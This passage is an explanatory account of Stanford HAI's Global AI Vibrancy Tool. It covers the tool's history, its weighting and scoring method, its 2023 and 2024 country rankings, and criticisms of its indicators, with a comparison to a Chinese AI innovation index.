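Fattorini's other large measurement project at Stanford is the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a public website that gives figures on AI research, investment and legislation in 36 countries and ranks them by a single score. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) explained the method, and *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) revised it. Fattorini is listed first on both papers, which don't list authors alphabetically, and Stanford names the tool as one of her two main tasks, so she probably had a larger part in it than in the cost study.

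### From comparison to ranking

According to Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), the tool first launched in 2017. That year, the AI Index published an experimental "AI Vibrancy Index" in Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017). The index combined trends in universities and industry to gauge how lively the whole field was, but did not compare countries.

The country comparison followed two years later, covering 28 countries and 34 indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *2019 AI Index Report* (2019). The team deliberately left out an overall ranking. Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019), in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*, called such comparisons "notoriously tricky" and let readers choose what to compare. Yoav Shoham, who chaired the steering committee, said in VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019) that adding up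 numbers to rank countries would "distort things", and that a ranking might be a good idea eventually but was "way premature". By the time of *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the team had rebuilt the tool to compare up to 26 countries on 22 indicators.

In November 2024 HAI published a ranking with the United States first and China second, the result Shoham had used as an example of what to avoid. Shoham co-wrote the methods paper with six others, including Ray Perrault and John Etchemendy, who also signed the 2019 report. The paper doesn't explain why a ranking was no longer premature. By then the team had more data, and there was more demand for a ranking. Maslej said at the launch that stories about which countries lead in AI had become more prominent than ever, and that the team wanted to ground them in fact.

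### How the score works

Fattorini and her colleagues define AI vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. Their score is a composite indicator, a single number built from many separate measures. The 2024 version has 42 indicators in eight groups, or pillars:

| Pillar | Weight | Share of total | One of its indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% | Notable machine learning models |
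| Economy | 8 | 22.9% | Private investment in AI |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% | Number of supercomputers |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% | AI laws passed |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% | Conference papers on responsible AI |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% | AI degree programmes in English |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% | Tone of social media posts about AI |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | Gender balance among people with AI skills |

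The indicators come in dollars, papers, percentages and megabits per second, so the team first puts them all on a scale from 0 to 100:

indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

In 2023, private investment in AI was $67.22 billion in the United States, the highest of any country, and $7.76 billion in China. The United States therefore scores 100 on this measure, and China scores about 11.5 if the lowest country is near zero.

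The team then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars:

pillar score = sum of (indicator weight × indicator score) ÷ sum of indicator weights

overall score = sum of (pillar weight × pillar score) ÷ sum of pillar weights

Private investment has 10 of the 63 weight points in the economy pillar, which has 8 of the 35 weight points overall, so the indicator makes up about 3.6% of the final score. The 88.5-point gap between the two countries on private investment adds about 3.2 points to the American lead.

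Every score depends on the highest and lowest countries, so a country can lose points without doing any worse. For 2025, Stanford HAI put private investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. On those figures China would score about 4.3, although its investment had grown by 60% in two years. HAI warned that private investment probably understates what China spends on AI, because the Chinese government invests through its own funds.

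### The choices behind the weights

Four senior members of the AI Index team, whom the paper does not name, each gave the pillars and indicators weights from 0 to 10. The team then used the median weight for each. The paper mentions two common alternatives. Equal weights are simple but may oversimplify, while weights derived statistically from how the indicators vary together are harder to interpret.

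The weights combine judgements of how much something matters and how good the data on it are. The four considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave each pillar a weight of only 2 because the data were limited. Three indicators have a weight of zero because they covered fewer than 40% of countries, so only 39 of the 42 affect the default ranking. Adjusting for data quality is a sensible precaution, but it means that a low weight does not necessarily mean the team thought a subject unimportant.

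Multiplying each indicator's weight by its pillar's weight gives some odd results. Having a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no indicator, makes up 4.4% of the final score, more than private investment or the number of notable models, at 3.7% each. A country's typical internet speed also makes up 3.7%, rising to about 5.1% in the 2023 ranking because another infrastructure indicator, exports of semiconductor parts, had no data that year. Internet speed is no more specific to AI than the share of people who use the internet, a measure in other indexes that Fattorini and colleagues argue may be too general to capture progress in AI.

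When a country has no figure, the team fills the gap with the median of the countries that do. This is fairly neutral if the true figure is just missing from the data, but it inflates the country's figure if the true one is zero. Only 42% of countries had a figure in 2023 for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on. If the other countries had produced none, the method still assigned them the median.

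The team normally required countries to have figures for an average of at least 70% of the indicators over three years. It made exceptions for Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey because of their strategic importance, and advised readers to treat their results with caution. Russia had figures for 55% of the indicators in 2023. As a result, much of its score reflects the median country.

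Even with those exceptions, the tool covers far fewer countries than some other indexes. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, covers 193, and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174. Those indexes measure how ready a country is to use AI. Fattorini and her colleagues wanted to measure AI activity itself, and data on that is harder to find for poorer countries.

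### The rankings for 2023 and 2024

The United States came first in the 2023 ranking with 70.06 points, followed by China with 40.17 and the United Kingdom with 27.21. India had 25.54, the United Arab Emirates 22.72 and France 22.54. Singapore was tenth with 18.15. Only about 9 points separated third place from tenth, and Fattorini and colleagues advised readers to interpret the order below the top few places less strictly.

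The gap between the Emirates and France, for example, was 0.18 points, and a change of about eight points in the rescaled score for the tone of social media posts would close it. The Emirates also ranked among the top three countries that year for public offerings of AI companies and for investment in minority stakes, and a few large deals can change both figures sharply from year to year. The researchers planned to add three- or five-year averages to reduce the effect of unusual years.

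The tool can also adjust the figures for population. On that basis Luxembourg led in 2023 with 46.84 points, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Even without the adjustment, Luxembourg came third for economic competitiveness, one of three narrower rankings in the paper, with 26.25 points to China's 27.09. Several of the indicators in that ranking are rates, such as the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills, so a small country can outscore a large one on them.

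For the 2025 edition, the team extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in global AI vibrancy index* reports that 23 indicators count towards the score, down from 42. Measures of education, the workforce and diversity were combined into one pillar, Talent, leaving seven pillars. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* still described the ranking as having 42 indicators in eight areas, which was the 2024 design.

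The United States scored 78.60 in the new ranking, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to the website AIgazine. India rose from fourth to third even though its score fell by about 4 points. The United Kingdom, which had 27.21 points a year earlier, must have dropped below 21.59. The change of method probably explains part of both movements, so comparing scores between the two editions does not reliably show which countries improved or declined.

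In April 2026 Stanford HAI wrote that it would update the tool by the end of the year. In mid-November its website still listed the 2025 edition as the latest.

### How well the ranking holds up

Economists and statisticians have long argued about composite indicators, especially about how to weight and combine the measures. An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, and including closely related measures can count the same strength twice. For example, the vibrancy score includes both the number of AI journal papers and the number of citations to them, and both the number of supercomputers and their total capacity.

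Fattorini and colleagues wrote that the tool follows best practice, including "thorough robustness checks", but the paper reports none. Sensitivity analysis would show how the ranking changes when the method does, but the paper mentions it only as a possible future feature, and only for how the team fills gaps in the data.

The paper's three narrower rankings do allow a rough test, because each amounts to setting the weights of everything else to zero:

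| Ranking for 2023 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | United States, 79.20 | China, 53.08 | India |
| Economic competitiveness | United States, 59.27 | China, 27.09 | Luxembourg, 26.25 |
| Policy, governance and public engagement | United States, 63.14 | United Kingdom, 60.21 | Belgium, 55.92 |

The United States leads all three areas, so it ranks first however they are weighted. Other countries' ranks depend much more on the weights. The United Kingdom is third overall but outside the top four for innovation, where Japan, ninth overall, ranks fourth. On policy alone, the United States and the United Kingdom are almost level.

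The trend over time is less certain than the American lead in any one year. According to the paper, the United States overtook China in 2018 and has pulled further ahead since. But only 26 of the 42 indicators had data for 2017, compared with 41 for 2023. The figures on responsible AI, foundation models, internet speed and social media all start after 2017. The early and late scores are therefore based on different sets of indicators, and the researchers advise caution when comparing years.

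The choice of indicators also affects the ranking. Fattorini and her colleagues wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries. A measure of use would probably have narrowed the American lead. Stanford HAI later reported that the United States ranked 24th in generative AI use, at 28.3% of people, compared with 61% in Singapore and 64% in the United Arab Emirates. The tool also left out the number of data centres, which would have helped the United States. The country has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other.

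### Counting papers on responsible AI

The responsible AI pillar is the clearest case of a measure that does not match its name. It counts the papers on subjects such as fairness, privacy and safety that a country's researchers submitted to six academic conferences. This measures how much research a country does on responsible AI, but not whether its companies test their products or its government uses AI fairly. A country could therefore get a high score even if its companies released dangerous systems.

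It also favours countries that have many AI researchers, whom the research pillar already counts. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They write that the pillar is not meant to fully represent a country's responsible AI, and that they gave it a low weight partly because it may overlap with research and development. They kept it to stress that the subject matters and to encourage other researchers to develop better measures.

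That is a fair reason to publish the data, but a weaker reason to include it in the score, where it can make a country look responsible merely because the country is large. Other organisations have tried to measure responsible AI separately. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) lists nine AI indexes, including the vibrancy tool and a Global Index on Responsible AI.

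The policy pillar has a similar weakness. Like the annual report, it counts AI laws, but their number shows little about how strictly a country regulates AI. The paper still cites the 23 AI laws passed in the United States since 2017 as evidence of a "proactive stance" on regulation.

### A Chinese ranking and the authors' answer

Detailed outside criticism of the tool is hard to find, but a rival ranking provides a rough check on its results. The ranking, by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and Peking University, compares 46 countries on 41 indicators. Its 2026 edition gave the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

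The United States is first and China second in both rankings, and no other country is close to either. In the Chinese index, the gap between the United States and China narrowed from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025. In the Stanford tool, it grew from about 30 points for 2023 to about 42 for 2024, although some of that growth may come from the new method.

Each team gives its own country a better result than the other team does, which shows that the gap between the two countries depends heavily on what a team counts. It doesn't prove bias, because the Chinese index also includes measures such as international cooperation, and a different set of indicators would change the gap anyway. The AI Index team's own work also shows that the gap varies by measure. Its 2026 report found that the best American and Chinese models were nearly equal in performance, so a country can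 have far more money and many more companies than its rival without having much better models.

The authors answer all such objections mainly by pointing out that the data are public and that users can set the weight of each pillar and indicator with a slider. Stanford HAI reported that Vanessa Parli, at the launch, called this unique among national AI indexes, but the methods paper lists the Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, as customisable too.

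Adjustable weights are a good answer to the complaint that four people at Stanford decided what matters. Anyone who thinks social media posts are irrelevant can set their weight to zero and see how the results change. But users can't weight something the team never measured, and changing the weights doesn't correct a wrong figure.

The data are also only partly open. Three companies, Quid, LinkedIn and Lightcast, supply 14 of the 42 indicators in the 2024 version, including all those in the economy, diversity and public opinion pillars. Users can download the results for each country but have to trust LinkedIn's judgement of who has AI skills. LinkedIn's membership is also much more complete in some countries than in others.
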